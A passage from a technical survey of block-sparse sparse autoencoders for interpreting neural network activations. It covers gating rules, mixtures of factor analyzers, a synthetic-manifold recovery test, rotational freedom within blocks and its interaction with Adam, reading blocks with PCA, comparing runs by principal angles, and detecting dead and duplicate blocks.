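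This is a worst case. Leakage from several features usually partly cancels, and an encoder that can differ from the decoder can learn to offset some of it. But no theorem covers the learned encoder, and Dalili and Mahdavi do not establish whether it selects the right blocks when several features are present.

The reason to accept the weaker guarantee is that greedy search takes more computation. With 20 active blocks, it multiplies by the whole dictionary 20 times per token instead of once, and it solves a growing least-squares problem. Greedy selection also has side effects. Jerpelea and Ananthram note that matching-pursuit SAEs, a flat design by Costa and colleagues that subtracts one latent at a time, encourage a new form of feature composition, where one unit combines several features.

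### Keeping the s largest blocks

The simplest one-pass gate keeps a fixed number of blocks:

$$z_g = \begin{cases} p_g & \text{if } \|p_g\| \text{ is among the } s \text{ largest,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

SASA and the vanilla and Grassmannian featurizers all activate exactly s blocks for every token, and the designer sets s directly. A selected block passes its code through unchanged, so there is no shrinkage. Because s is fixed, a token with two features gets as many blocks as a token with forty.

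The reconstruction loss sends gradients only to the encoder and decoder columns of the selected blocks. The selection itself has no useful gradient, because a small change in the encoder either leaves the set of selected blocks unchanged or abruptly swaps one block for another. The gradient therefore never indicates that block 17 would have been a better choice than block 12. A block that always ranks just below the cutoff is not updated by the reconstruction loss, and many dead blocks arise this way.

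Ranking by norm also requires the norms to be comparable across blocks. Doubling a block's encoder matrix and halving its decoder matrix leaves its contribution unchanged when the gate selects it, but the gate then selects it more often. To keep drifting scales from corrupting the selection, Fel and colleagues limit each decoder block in the vanilla version to a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of at most 1. The Grassmannian version avoids the problem with orthonormal columns and one scale factor shared by all blocks. SASA's rank penalty does not help, because it acts on the product $D_gE_g$, which the rescaling does not change. The theory for SASA does not constrain the scale of either matrix, so an implementation should add a constraint or rank blocks by the norm of their decoded output $D_gp_g$.

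### Group Lasso and the block soft-threshold

The Group Lasso replaces the count of active blocks with the sum of their norms:

$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{g=1}^{G} \|z_g\|_2 .$$

For a fixed dictionary, this objective is convex in the code, so a search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Fel and colleagues note that the penalty is exactly the one that gives the most probable code if the prior on an active block's norm is a Laplace distribution instead of the uniform ball they used to derive the block count.

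Like the $\ell_1$ penalty, a sum of norms produces exact zeros. The gradient of $\lambda\|z_g\|$ has length $\lambda$ however short $z_g$ is, so a weak block keeps shrinking until it reaches zero. Within a block, the penalty depends only on the code's length, so the codes (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a penalty of $5\lambda$. The $\ell_1$ penalty would be $7\lambda$ for the first and $5\lambda$ for the second. The sum of norms therefore removes the incentive to add extra directions within a feature's subspace.

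The matching gate is the block soft-threshold,

$$z_g = \max\!\Big(1-\frac{\theta_g}{\|p_g\|},\,0\Big)\,p_g ,$$

with one learned threshold $\theta_g$ per block. It is the exact minimiser of $\tfrac12\|p_g - z\|^2 + \theta_g\|z\|$. The best z must point in the same direction as $p_g$, and choosing its length r to minimise $\tfrac12(\|p_g\|-r)^2+\theta_g r$ gives $r = \|p_g\|-\theta_g$, or zero if that is negative. One forward pass through this gate amounts to one step of an iterative solver for the Group Lasso problem.

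The gate shortens the code of every active block by the same length, $\theta_g$. With $\theta_g = 1$, a code of norm 10 becomes 9 and a code of norm 2 becomes 1. Longer decoder columns cannot undo this shrinkage for all inputs, because scaling by 10/9 restores the strong code but leaves the weak one at about 1.1. The gate changes a code's length but not its direction, so a ring centred on the origin would stay a ring, but a shape whose points lie at different distances from the origin would change its proportions.

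Gradients are smoother than with a fixed count, but inactive blocks still receive none. For an active block, an error in the length of the code passes back to the encoder at full strength, while an error in its direction is multiplied by $1-\theta_g/\|p_g\|$. With a norm $\|p_g\|$ of 2 and a threshold $\theta_g$ of 1, the gradient for a point's position around the ring is therefore half as strong as the gradient for its distance from the center. The threshold also receives a gradient from every token on which its block is active, because raising it shortens the output, so training can learn each block's threshold directly.

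The number of active blocks now results from training and depends on $\lambda$, the thresholds and the data. Different tokens can use different numbers of blocks, but hitting a target by adjusting $\lambda$ alone is awkward. Fel and colleagues apply the penalty only when the number of active blocks exceeds a target. When it applies, the penalty shortens the codes and turns blocks off. Otherwise only the reconstruction loss acts, and blocks can become active again. They found that this controlled the number of active blocks better than tuning $\lambda$, though they call it a practical device and leave a more principled method to future work. The codes still shrink when the penalty is off, because the soft-threshold subtracts $\theta_g$ on every forward pass. Another drawback of this gate is that Group Lasso blocks concentrate on a few of their dimensions, as described above for DINOv3.

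### Batch-level selection and learned cutoffs

BatchTopK is a popular compromise between a fixed count and a penalty for flat SAEs. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the method, which pools the encoder outputs of all B tokens in a batch, keeps the largest k × B, and sets the rest to zero. After training, a fixed threshold estimated from the training statistics replaces the batch selection, so a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

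The block version would keep the s × B largest block norms in the batch. Tokens would then have s active blocks on average, complicated tokens could have more than simple ones, and the selected codes would not shrink. But because one cutoff applies to the whole batch, tokens with unusually large activations would get a disproportionate number of blocks. Fel and colleagues select per token and leave batch-level variants of their featurizers to future work. By their account, SMixAE, the mixture of small autoencoders, already selects its units by norm across a batch, so batch selection has been published for multidimensional units but not for plain subspace dictionaries. The benefit may be small, since flat SAEs in Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 comparison scored 99.7% on next-token prediction with batch selection and 99.6% with per-token selection.

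JumpReLU is the other main option for flat SAEs. It leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. A block version keeps $p_g$ unchanged when $\|p_g\| > \theta_g$. This rule is exact when the blocks are perpendicular and each has its own threshold. It avoids shrinkage and lets the number of active blocks vary, but the output jumps when the threshold crosses a block's norm, so training needs an approximate gradient for $\theta_g$. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active units, but only in the dictionary of mixed block sizes, where it and every other gate failed. They did not test it on equal-sized blocks.

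### Larger blocks win on noise

Mixed sizes break norm-based gates for a simple reason. Suppose an activation contains only noise, with variance v in every direction. If block g has orthonormal columns $u_1, \dots, u_b$, its response to the noise $\varepsilon$ has expected squared norm

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|D_g^\top \varepsilon\|^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{b} \mathbb{E}\,(u_j^\top\varepsilon)^2 = b\,v .$$

When no feature is present, a block of three directions has three times the expected squared norm of a single direction. For Gaussian noise and perpendicular blocks, the block of three has the larger norm about 82% of the time. Larger blocks also pick up more leakage from other features. If all blocks have the same size, noise and leakage raise every score equally.

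The Bayesian penalty for an active block, $\lambda = \sigma^2\log\big(\tfrac{1-\pi}{\pi}V\big)$, depends on the block's dimension b, because the volume V of the ball of radius R that holds the codes is proportional to $R^b$. Fel and colleagues conclude that the threshold rises with b, so a larger block must improve reconstruction more to be active.

There is a catch in using this formula directly. The value of V depends on the units of the activations, and for R below 1 the volume can fall as b grows. The problem comes from comparing the probability that a block is off with a probability density over the positions of an active block. Averaging over those positions instead, and comparing the total probability of "on" with that of "off", replaces V by $V/(2\pi\sigma^2)^{b/2}$, which has no units. For perpendicular blocks, the rule then keeps block g when

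$$\|p_g\|^2 > 2\sigma^2\left[\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \log\frac{V}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{b/2}}\right].$$

Take blocks that are active on one token in 200, with codes up to ten noise standard deviations long. In units of $\sigma$, the cutoffs are:

| Block size b | Typical norm from noise alone | Bayesian cutoff on the norm | Cutoff if scores are divided by √b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
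| 2 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 9.4 |

The last column assumes the same cutoff for single directions and scales it by $\sqrt b$ for larger blocks. Dividing by $\sqrt b$ equalises the noise but also shrinks the signal, so a three-dimensional feature of strength 5 would pass the Bayesian test but fail the normalised one. This fits Jerpelea and Ananthram's result with a mixed-size dictionary, where dividing by $\sqrt b$ reversed the bias of plain norms and single directions were selected too often.

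For block sizes one to three, the Bayesian cutoff on the norm rises almost linearly, by about 0.4 per added dimension. The size penalty that Jerpelea and Ananthram subtracted from each norm is therefore close to the theoretical correction. Since that penalty also failed, a better score alone is unlikely to make mixed block sizes work.

### What a rectifier does inside a block

Applying the ReLU of ordinary SAEs to a block's coordinates limits the shapes the block can represent. If $a_1, \dots, a_b$ cannot be negative, the output $\sum_j a_j u_j$ can only reach the cone between the columns. With two perpendicular columns, this cone is a quarter of the plane. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle centred on the origin, with Monday along the first column, only Monday and Tuesday fall in that quarter. With $b$ perpendicular columns, the cone covers $1/2^b$ of the directions,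 which is one in 64 for a block of six.

Nonnegative coefficients can cover a whole subspace if the block has extra columns. Three directions at 120 degrees to each other reach every point of a plane, and in general b + 1 suitably placed columns cover b dimensions. A constant offset could also shift the ring into the cone that nonnegative coefficients reach, provided the offset appears whenever the feature is active. Signed codes need neither extra columns nor an offset, so block-sparse featurizers omit the ReLU and use each block's norm to determine whether it is active.

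The argument that a ReLU restricts the code to a cone applies to a strict ReLU on the final coordinates, so it fits SMixAE less exactly. According to Fel and colleagues' appendix, SMixAE applies a leaky ReLU, which scales negative values down instead of removing them, in a wider space, and then maps the result linearly to each unit's low-dimensional code. This code can be negative, and the leaky ReLU blocks no direction completely, although it can still distort the code.

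### A sum of blocks or a mixture of regions

The mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) has a different kind of gate. Each region has a Gaussian density with centre $\mu_j$ and covariance $C_j = W_jW_j^\top + \Psi$, where $\Psi$ is diagonal noise shared by all regions. The responsibility of region j for an activation is

$$r_j(x) = \frac{\pi_j\,\mathcal N(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)}{\sum_i \pi_i\,\mathcal N(x \mid \mu_i, C_i)} ,$$

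where $\pi_j$ is the region's overall weight. A subspace gate scores how much of the activation lies inside a block. The responsibility instead depends on how far the activation is from the region's centre, with distance along the region's own directions counting for less. The Gaussian density also includes a factor that falls as the region's volume grows, so the mixture corrects for size automatically. The gate is smooth, there is no s to set, and each region receives a gradient in proportion to its responsibility, which can still be vanishingly small for a region far from the data.

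Fel and colleagues describe MFA as the special case of a block model with exactly one active block, because its responsibilities sum to one. A weighted average of two regions' reconstructions cannot in general equal the sum of a point from each, so each combination of features that occur together needs its own region. With four of 128 features active at a time, there are about 10.7 million combinations, while the largest MFAs that Shafran and colleagues trained have 32,000 regions.

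The mixture can represent more than this count suggests, since each region also has ten directions of its own. A region centred on the word "Tuesday" could use one of them to distinguish legal from casual contexts. Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and found some similar narrow regions, such as one for the word "in", whose internal variation follows the context. Other regions were broad and covered a theme such as films. As they added regions, the regions became narrower, more so in Gemma than in Llama.

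They base their case for regions on evidence that language-model activations form clusters by meaning, with few directions of variation within each cluster. They found that both a region's location and an activation's offset from it were interpretable. In the SAEs they compared, by contrast, an average of 75% of the features active on a token were not directly interpretable from its context. Their regions were also better than SAE features at locating the part of an activation responsible for a behaviour, and in most settings moving an activation towards a region's centre steered the model more effectively than using SAE features. But they also found that a broad concept such as emotions spreads over several neighbouring regions, so the mixture still splits concepts, though into local patches instead of directions.

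### The test on synthetic manifolds

Fel and colleagues tested these assumptions on synthetic data with known features. They built 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were one-dimensional, and the rest were circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices. Each feature occupied a random subspace of one to three dimensions. Each sample was the sum of points from exactly four features, chosen uniformly, with no noise. They centred each feature at the origin and rescaled it to the same average size so that the Swiss rolls' large coordinates wouldn't dominate the loss. They trained on 300,000 samples and evaluated on another 100,000.

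To score a dictionary, they matched each feature to the block whose firing best predicted the feature's presence. They then reconstructed the feature's contribution $m$ from that block alone and computed

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \|m - \hat m\|^2}{\sum \|m - \bar m\|^2}$$

over the samples containing the feature, where $\bar m$ is the average contribution. A value of 1 means that one block recovered the feature perfectly. For the flat SAE, they allowed as many latents as the feature had dimensions, which is a generous reading of recovery by one unit. The reference was an oracle that knew the four true subspaces and solved for the contributions by least squares.

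| Method | Mean recovery | After repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle with the true subspaces | 0.99 | |
| Three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | about 0.53 | |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

In 128 dimensions, some pairs among this many random subspaces overlap by 0.3 or more, so the worst-case guarantee for greedy search covers at most two active features. With four active features, the block dictionaries' one-pass encoders still came close to the oracle.

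Fel and colleagues repaired SMixAE with two changes, whose effects they do not separate. They removed the leaky ReLU, so that the code was signed throughout, and replaced batch-level selection with selection of the s largest blocks on each sample. The second change suits the data particularly well because every sample contains exactly four features, so letting the number of active blocks vary between samples can only introduce errors. Real tokens have varying numbers of features, so the two selection rules could rank differently on them.

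MFA's averaging over regions also limited how well it reconstructed the whole activation, and $R^2$ levelled off near 0.47. The repair kept the subspaces that MFA had learned and discarded its responsibilities. For each activation, it chose the few best-fitting subspaces and solved one joint least-squares problem over them, with an optional short round of further training as a block dictionary. $R^2$ rose to 0.88, which suggests that the mixture had learned useful subspaces even though it couldn't add them. This result isn't directly comparable with those of the one-pass encoders, because the repaired decoder solves a least-squares problem for every activation. Fel and colleagues call the repair a heuristic that abandons the model's own assumptions.

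The data are additive by design. They follow the definition in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, from which Fel and colleagues also derive block sparsity, so the test measures whether each dictionary can recover features when that definition is true. This gives additive models an advantage. Centring every feature at the origin increases the advantage, because it removes the distinct locations that region centres are meant to capture and puts the rings where a rectified code has most trouble. Data drawn from separated clusters would probably favour MFA. According to Fel and colleagues, Francel's SMixAE paper had already reported that the method fails on this additive task. The test doesn't settle whether a language model's activations look more like sums or more like clusters.

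The block dictionaries' scores are also the best from a sweep over b, G and s, chosen with the true features known. Jerpelea and Ananthram used a similar collection of 128 features and a single setting of the Grassmannian featurizer, with 256 three-dimensional blocks, four of them active. Mean recovery was 0.77, against 0.36 for the latents of a flat SAE with the same number of parameters. Two methods that group the SAE's latents after training, based on firing statistics, raised its score to 0.60 and 0.65. When Jerpelea and Ananthram made some features tend to occur together, the block dictionary still scored 0.77, but the grouped scores fell to 0.41 and 0.59 because the methods could mistake co-occurring features for parts of one feature.

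## Rotational freedom inside a block

A block defines a subspace but no particular axes within it, so the gates score the block by the norm of its code. Two dictionaries can use different columns for the same subspace and still produce the same reconstructions.

### One block in two bases

Take a block of two columns in a three-dimensional activation space, $u_1 = (1,0,0)$ and $u_2 = (0,1,0)$. On some token its code is (3, 4), so its contribution is (3, 4, 0), with norm 5. Now turn the axes by 53 degrees, which gives the columns $u_1' = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $u_2' = (-0.8, 0.6, 0)$. The new code is

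$$(0.6\cdot 3 + 0.8\cdot 4,\; -0.8\cdot 3 + 0.6\cdot 4) = (5, 0).$$

The contribution is $5u_1' = (3, 4, 0)$, as before, and the norm of the code is still 5. The same holds for any block size and any orthogonal b × b matrix Q:

$$(D_gQ)(Q^\top z_g) = D_g z_g, \qquad \|Q^\top z_g\| = \|z_g\| .$$

If the encoder matrix changes from $E_g$ to $Q^\top E_g$ (and any offset rotates with it), the block produces the rotated code on every token. The gate then selects the same blocks, and the reconstruction and loss do not change. A Group Lasso penalty would also stay the same, but an $\ell_1$ penalty would change.

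A block of b columns has b(b − 1)/2 independent rotation angles, which gives one for blocks of two, three for blocks of three and 15 for blocks of six. SASA's main GPT-2 dictionary has 4,096 blocks of six, so it has 61,440 such angles, compared with about 38 million encoder and decoder weights.

### Stretched bases

If the columns need not be orthonormal, any invertible matrix A can replace Q, because $(D_gA)(A^{-1}z_g)$ is the same contribution. Unlike Q, A can change the length of the code. The previous section described the simplest case, in which doubling a block's encoder and halving its decoder makes the block pass the gate more often. Stretching the code unevenly causes a subtler problem.

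Suppose a block of two holds the weekday ring, centred on the origin with radius 5 and with Monday along the first column. If the first column is halved in length and the second is doubled, the first coordinate of the code must double and the second must halve to keep the contributions the same.

| Day | Code norm, orthonormal columns | Code norm, stretched columns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 5.0 | 10.0 |
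| Tuesday, Sunday | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Thursday, Friday | 5.0 | 9.1 |

Suppose another block with a code norm of 4 competes for the last active place. With orthonormal columns, the gate selects the weekday block on all seven days, but with stretched columns it drops the block on Wednesdays and Saturdays. The block still has the right subspace and reconstructs every day perfectly when active, but someone looking at its top tokens would conclude that it doesn't represent those two days. The loss doesn't directly push the columns back towards equal lengths, because the selection step has no useful gradient.

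Ranking blocks by the norm of their decoded output, $\|D_gp_g\|$, fixes both cases for any A. It also takes little compute, since $\|D_gp_g\|^2 = p_g^\top(D_g^\top D_g)p_g$ and each block needs only the b × b matrix $D_g^\top D_g$. Dalili and Mahdavi use the decoded norm when they evaluate whole blocks, but their gate ranks the raw codes.

### What depends on the basis

A block's subspace and the vector the block adds to the reconstruction do not depend on the choice of basis, so neither does any result that uses only these two. For example, Dalili and Mahdavi took the block whose norm best separated month names from other tokens in Mistral-7B and removed the part of the hidden state that lay in its subspace. On prompts that called for a month name, the probability that the model's next token was one fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. A random control left it at 86.1%. The same intervention for weekdays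 lowered the probability from 90.0% to 45.2%. Any basis for those subspaces would have given the same numbers.

The meaning of a single coordinate depends on the choice of basis. If the first axis of the weekday block points at Monday, the tokens with the highest first coordinate are Mondays, followed by Tuesdays and Sundays. Rotating the basis by 154 degrees makes them Thursdays, followed by Wednesdays and Fridays. An automatic labelling tool would label the coordinate "Monday" in the first case and "Thursday" in the second, though the two dictionaries are equivalent. Adding 3 to that coordinate would also steer the model towards different days in the two cases.

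Matching columns between training runs fails for the same reason. Flat SAE comparisons often look for pairs of decoder directions with a cosine near 1. If two runs learn the same six-dimensional subspace but with randomly rotated bases, the best match for a given column has an average cosine of about 0.70. A threshold of 0.9 would reject nearly all of these matches.

The training objective can also depend on the choice of coordinates by accident. SASA's auxiliary loss, which trains unused parts of the dictionary on what the active blocks missed, selects the individual coordinates with the largest values. Rotating a code from (5, 0) to (3, 4) can therefore change which of its coordinates are selected, and a code of (−5, 0) is unlikely to have any selected. The corresponding loss of Fel and colleagues selects whole blocks by norm, so it preserves the rotational symmetry.

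### The constraints and what each removes

The Grassmannian featurizer of Fel and colleagues has the strictest constraint, with orthonormal columns and a tied encoder. If $\gamma$ is the learned scale that all blocks share, an active block contributes $\gamma D_gD_g^\top x$. The matrix $D_gD_g^\top$ is the projector onto the block's subspace, which keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and discards the rest. The basis can still be rotated, but this leaves the projector unchanged and so changes nothing the dictionary computes.

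Adam's updates do not keep a block's columns orthonormal, so Fel and colleagues restore orthonormality with a QR decomposition. This keeps the direction of the first column, subtracts from each later column its components along the earlier ones, and rescales every column to unit length. The corrected columns span the same subspace. The columns drifted slowly enough that correcting them every 20 steps sufficed, which saves computing time. A drawback of tying the encoder to the decoder is that the encoder cannot learn to offset leakage from overlapping blocks.

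The vanilla featurizer leaves the encoder unconstrained and only limits the Frobenius norm of each decoder block to at most 1. Rotation does not change this norm, so the limit favours no basis. The limit also allows columns of unequal length. For example, two perpendicular columns of lengths 0.95 and 0.31 satisfy it, and the code norm then varies by a factor of three around a ring. Because the limit is only an upper one, a decoder block can also shrink while its encoder grows, which inflates the block's score. Rescaling each decoder block to a norm of exactly 1 would prevent this. For a Group Lasso penalty, the upper limit is what matters, since longer decoder columns allow shorter codes and so a smaller penalty.

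SASA's training code, unlike its theory, rescales every decoder column to unit length. This fixes the columns' scale but doesn't make them perpendicular. If two unit columns are 30 degrees apart, contributions of norm 5 have code norms from 3.7 to 13.7, depending on direction. Unit length also restricts rotation, since rotating two non-perpendicular columns generally makes one longer and the other shorter. The basis that remains is the one whose columns have equal lengths, which has no connection to the feature's meaning.

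Any invertible A cancels out of the product $D_gE_g$, so SASA's nuclear-norm penalty favours no basis but cannot stop scale from drifting. Dalili and Mahdavi cite an identity that suggests a remedy:

$$\|D_gE_g\|_* = \min \tfrac12\big(\|D_g\|_F^2 + \|E_g\|_F^2\big),$$

where the minimum runs over all pairs of matrices with the same product. For a block of one column with decoder length 1 and encoder length 1, the right-hand expression is 1. If the decoder shrinks to 0.5 and the encoder grows to 2, the product is unchanged but the expression rises to 2.125. Ordinary weight decay of equal strength on both matrices would therefore act as a rank penalty and also pull the two back into balance, leaving only rotations free. Dalili and Mahdavi compute the nuclear norm directly and train without weight decay. The alternative would need them to drop the unit-length rule, which holds the decoder's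 share of the sum constant.

| Constraint | Overall scale | Uneven stretch | Rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | free | free | free |
| Norm limit on each decoder block | decoder can shrink but not grow | free | free |
| Unit-length decoder columns | fixed | limited | limited |
| Orthonormal columns, tied encoder | fixed | impossible | free, with no effect |
| Nuclear norm of $D_gE_g$ | free | free | free |
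| Equal weight decay on $D_g$ and $E_g$ | balanced | balanced | free |

### Flat directions and Adam

Rotating a block does not change the loss. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) calls an optimiser rotation-equivariant if rotating the parameters rotates its whole path with them, and proves that stochastic gradient descent has this property. Plain gradient descent therefore gives exactly the same loss curve from a rotated starting point.

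Uneven scale, in contrast, can slow gradient descent. For a single column with decoder length d′ and encoder length e′, the largest stable learning rate near the optimum is proportional to $1/(d'^2 + e'^2)$. Lengths of 0.1 and 10 have the same product as lengths of 1 and 1 but need a learning rate 50 times smaller.

Fel and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, as do Dalili and Mahdavi. Adam is not rotation-equivariant because it divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's own gradients. The first step therefore depends only on the sign of each weight's gradient. If the gradient for one row of a two-column decoder block is (3, 4), Adam changes both entries by the learning rate, so the row moves along the 45-degree diagonal. In a basis turned by 53 degrees, the same gradient is (5, 0), and Adam changes only one entry. On the original axes, this step is at 53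 degrees and 71% as long as the diagonal one, so two dictionaries that started as the same function differ after one step.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on how much this matters. It studies matrices written as a product $UV^\top$, where rotating both factors leaves the product unchanged. With $U = D_g$ and $V = E_g^\top$, the product is the map of a single block. One task was to recover a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it. Adam's solutions had an error of 57% and an effective rank of 14.5. A variant with one step-size estimate shared by all weights had an error of 20% and an effective rank of 5.4, but needed about eight times as many steps. Sharing the estimate only within each row of a factor, which is enough to make the update independent of the basis, gave an error of 46%. Basis dependence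 thus explains about 30% of Adam's extra error on this task, and the unequal step sizes explain the rest.

Singh also trained pairs of small transformers whose attention weights differed at the start only by a rotation that left the network's output unchanged. After training with Adam, the matrix product that determines the attention scores differed by 56% between the two copies. In a similar test on low-rank adapters (small trainable matrices added to a frozen model), the products also diverged, but the losses on held-out text differed by less than 0.001. So Adam can reach different solutions that fit about equally well.

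These experiments have no gate or dictionary, and there appears to be no published test of rotated starting points or different optimisers on a block-sparse dictionary. Singh's results show that the end point depends on the axes, but not that Adam aligns features with them, so they give no reason to treat a block's columns as meaningful. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) also finds that rotation can change the kind of classifier Adam learns, but it rotates the data. For a dictionary, that would mean rotating the activations rather than the basis inside a block.

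If Adam's higher effective rank carried over to free-encoder blocks, they might keep weak dimensions that their features don't need. This is unlikely to be the main source of the long tails in the DINOv3 blocks, because the Grassmannian blocks had similar tails even though their orthonormal, tied columns pass every direction through at the same strength.

Singh's paired design would show, with little compute, whether Adam breaks the rotational symmetry. It trains a small dictionary, a copy with every block rotated at random at the start, and a control copy with its starting weights changed by about one part in ten million, all on the same data in the same order. If the rotated copy's products $D_gE_g$ drift much further from the original than the control's, Adam is breaking the symmetry. A possible fix is to share one step-size estimate across the b entries in each row of $D_g$ and in each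 column of $E_g$. *VectorAdam for Rotation Equivariant Geometry Optimization* (2022) proves rotation equivariance for a version of Adam designed for geometric problems, but leaves open how much the property helps with network weights.

### Reading a block

Fel and colleagues read two things from a block. The norm of its code shows where the feature is present and how strongly, like the activation of a flat latent. For the position within the feature, they collect the block's contributions $m = D_gz_g$ on all the tokens where it fires and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the contributions vary most. With these directions as the columns of $V_g$, the position is

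$$u_g = V_g^\top D_g z_g .$$

For images, they map the first three coordinates to red, green and blue, so a patch's colour shows its position in the feature.

PCA should use the contributions rather than the codes, because the codes also reflect any stretch in the basis. The weekday ring has equal variance in its two directions and a stable rank of 2. In the stretched basis described above, its codes have variances of 50 and 3.1 and a stable rank of 1.06, so the ring looks almost like a line. Fel and colleagues compute their DINOv3 rank statistics from the codes. This causes no problem for the Grassmannian featurizer, but the statistics for the vanilla and Group Lasso versions may partly reflect the basis.

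A block's norm sometimes depends on a feature's value as well as its presence. The norm is constant around a ring centred on the origin, but it varies along a feature whose points lie at different distances from the origin. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models under a moving sun and found a DINOv3 block whose norm followed the scene's brightness at every height of the sun.

PCA also cannot determine the sign of an axis, and if two directions have equal variance, it returns an arbitrary rotation of them. If the days of the week form a perfect ring, PCA finds the plane and the order of the days, but Monday's position on the ring is arbitrary. Fel and colleagues' published formula does not subtract the mean, so if every contribution shares a large offset, the first axis points along the offset and the variation of interest appears only in later axes.

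Ordering axes by variance also doesn't guarantee that each axis means anything. Dalili and Mahdavi found a GPT-2 block that responds to days, months, years and seasons, and PCA of its codes puts these categories in separate regions. The leading axes of such a block may separate the categories, and it could take a second PCA on weekday tokens alone to show the order of the weekdays. In Mistral-7B, the average codes for the twelve months form a complete ring in calendar order inside one block. Dalili and Mahdavi say that learning a subspace does not by itself provide interpretable coordinates and that their interpretations often rely on manual inspection.

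Steering can avoid coordinates by targeting points the block has produced. Fel and colleagues did this in SDXL, an image generator, with blocks of sixteen columns. They fitted a flexible grid to the cloud of contributions from one block and generated an image from each grid point. Neighbouring points gave similar images, but the grid's axes had no clear meaning.

### Comparing two runs

Two runs on the same activations can be compared through their subspaces. Suppose a block in run A has the columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a block in run B has (0.707, 0.612, 0.354) and (−0.707, 0.612, 0.354). The inner products between their columns are

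$$D_A^\top D_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.707 & -0.707 \\ 0.612 & 0.612 \end{pmatrix}.$$

No pair of columns has a cosine above 0.71, so comparing them column by column gives no good match. The singular values of this matrix, 1 and 0.866, are the cosines of the principal angles, which measure how far apart two subspaces are. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. Here the angles are 0 and 30 degrees, so the planes share a line and are tilted 30 degrees apart around it. Rotating either basis changes the matrix but not its singular values.

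The sum of the squared cosines is a convenient single score. It equals the sum of the squared entries of $D_A^\top D_B$, and also the trace of the product of the two projectors, so it can be computed without singular values. In the example it is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75, out of a maximum of 2. The columns of each block must be orthonormal; if they are not, a QR decomposition before the comparison is enough.

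The example slightly overstates the match, because any two planes through the origin in three dimensions share a line. Chance overlap is small in high dimensions. Two random six-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have an expected score of 36/768, or about 0.05, out of 6. To match whole dictionaries of 4,096 blocks, one can multiply the two decoders once, sum the squares in each 6 × 6 tile and pair the blocks with the highest scores. For each matched pair, the singular vectors of $D_A^\top D_B$ give the rotation that best aligns the two bases. The codes can then be compared coordinate by coordinate.

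Unused dimensions can lower the score of two blocks that match well. If a feature needs two dimensions and both runs give it six, the other four may point anywhere, and the score could be near 2 out of 6 even when the two needed dimensions match perfectly. Comparing only the principal directions that carry most of each block's variance is better. Jerpelea and Ananthram use a measure of this kind, restricted to the directions that blocks use, in one of their experiments.

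Runs can also divide features among blocks differently. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten Grassmannian dictionaries on their 128 synthetic features, changing only the random seed. Straight segments, spheres, helices and tori almost always ended up in one block each, while the other shapes needed one block in some runs and two in others, or were not recovered. Principal angles are defined for subspaces of different dimensions, so they can be used to compare a block from one run with the combined span of two blocks from another.

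Jerpelea and Ananthram compared seeds by correlating the blocks' firing patterns, which does not depend on the basis. For two of the runs, most blocks had one clear partner, though the match was weaker for features that tend to split. They also used this method to pair blocks from DINOv3 and CLIP, because it works even between models whose activation spaces have no common directions. Firing correlation cannot distinguish two blocks that hold the same feature from two that hold different features that occur together. Subspace overlap can miss related blocks, because two blocks that split one feature can be almost perpendicular.

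## Dead, duplicate and collapsed blocks

The measures that compare two training runs can be used to find blocks within a single dictionary that have learned nearly the same subspace. A dictionary can also waste columns on blocks that never fire, or on blocks that fire but use only one or two of their dimensions.

### How each failure appears in the logs

A dead block has a firing rate (the share of tokens on which it is active) at or near zero. Since s of the G blocks fire on every token, the average rate is s/G, or 0.49% for SASA's GPT-2 dictionary with 20 active blocks out of 4,096. Researchers choose how long a block must go without firing to count as dead. Dalili and Mahdavi use 100 training steps on GPT-2, about 410,000 tokens, in which the average block would fire 2,000 times. A working block whose feature occurs once in a million tokens has about a 66% chance of staying inactive that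 long. The window also has to grow with G, since the average block fires only once in 50,000 tokens when 20 of a million blocks are active.

A dead block wastes b columns, compared with one for a dead latent in a flat SAE, because the gate switches a block's columns together. A column that would be useful alone cannot fire without the rest. If 10% of SASA's 4,096 blocks died, the dictionary would lose about 2,460 columns. Training would still spend compute on them, since the encoder computes every block's code before the gate applies.

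Duplicate blocks can fire at normal rates, so finding them requires computing principal angles between blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi checked the 500 most active blocks of a GPT-2 dictionary with 2,048 blocks of six. They took the principal directions holding 90% of the variance of each block's output, then found the largest cosine between those directions for each pair of blocks. The median was 0.131, about what two random five-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would give. Roughly 200 pairs (0.16%) exceeded 0.5, but these are not necessarily duplicates, because two blocks can share one direction and differ in the others. The check did not cover the less active three quarters of the dictionary.

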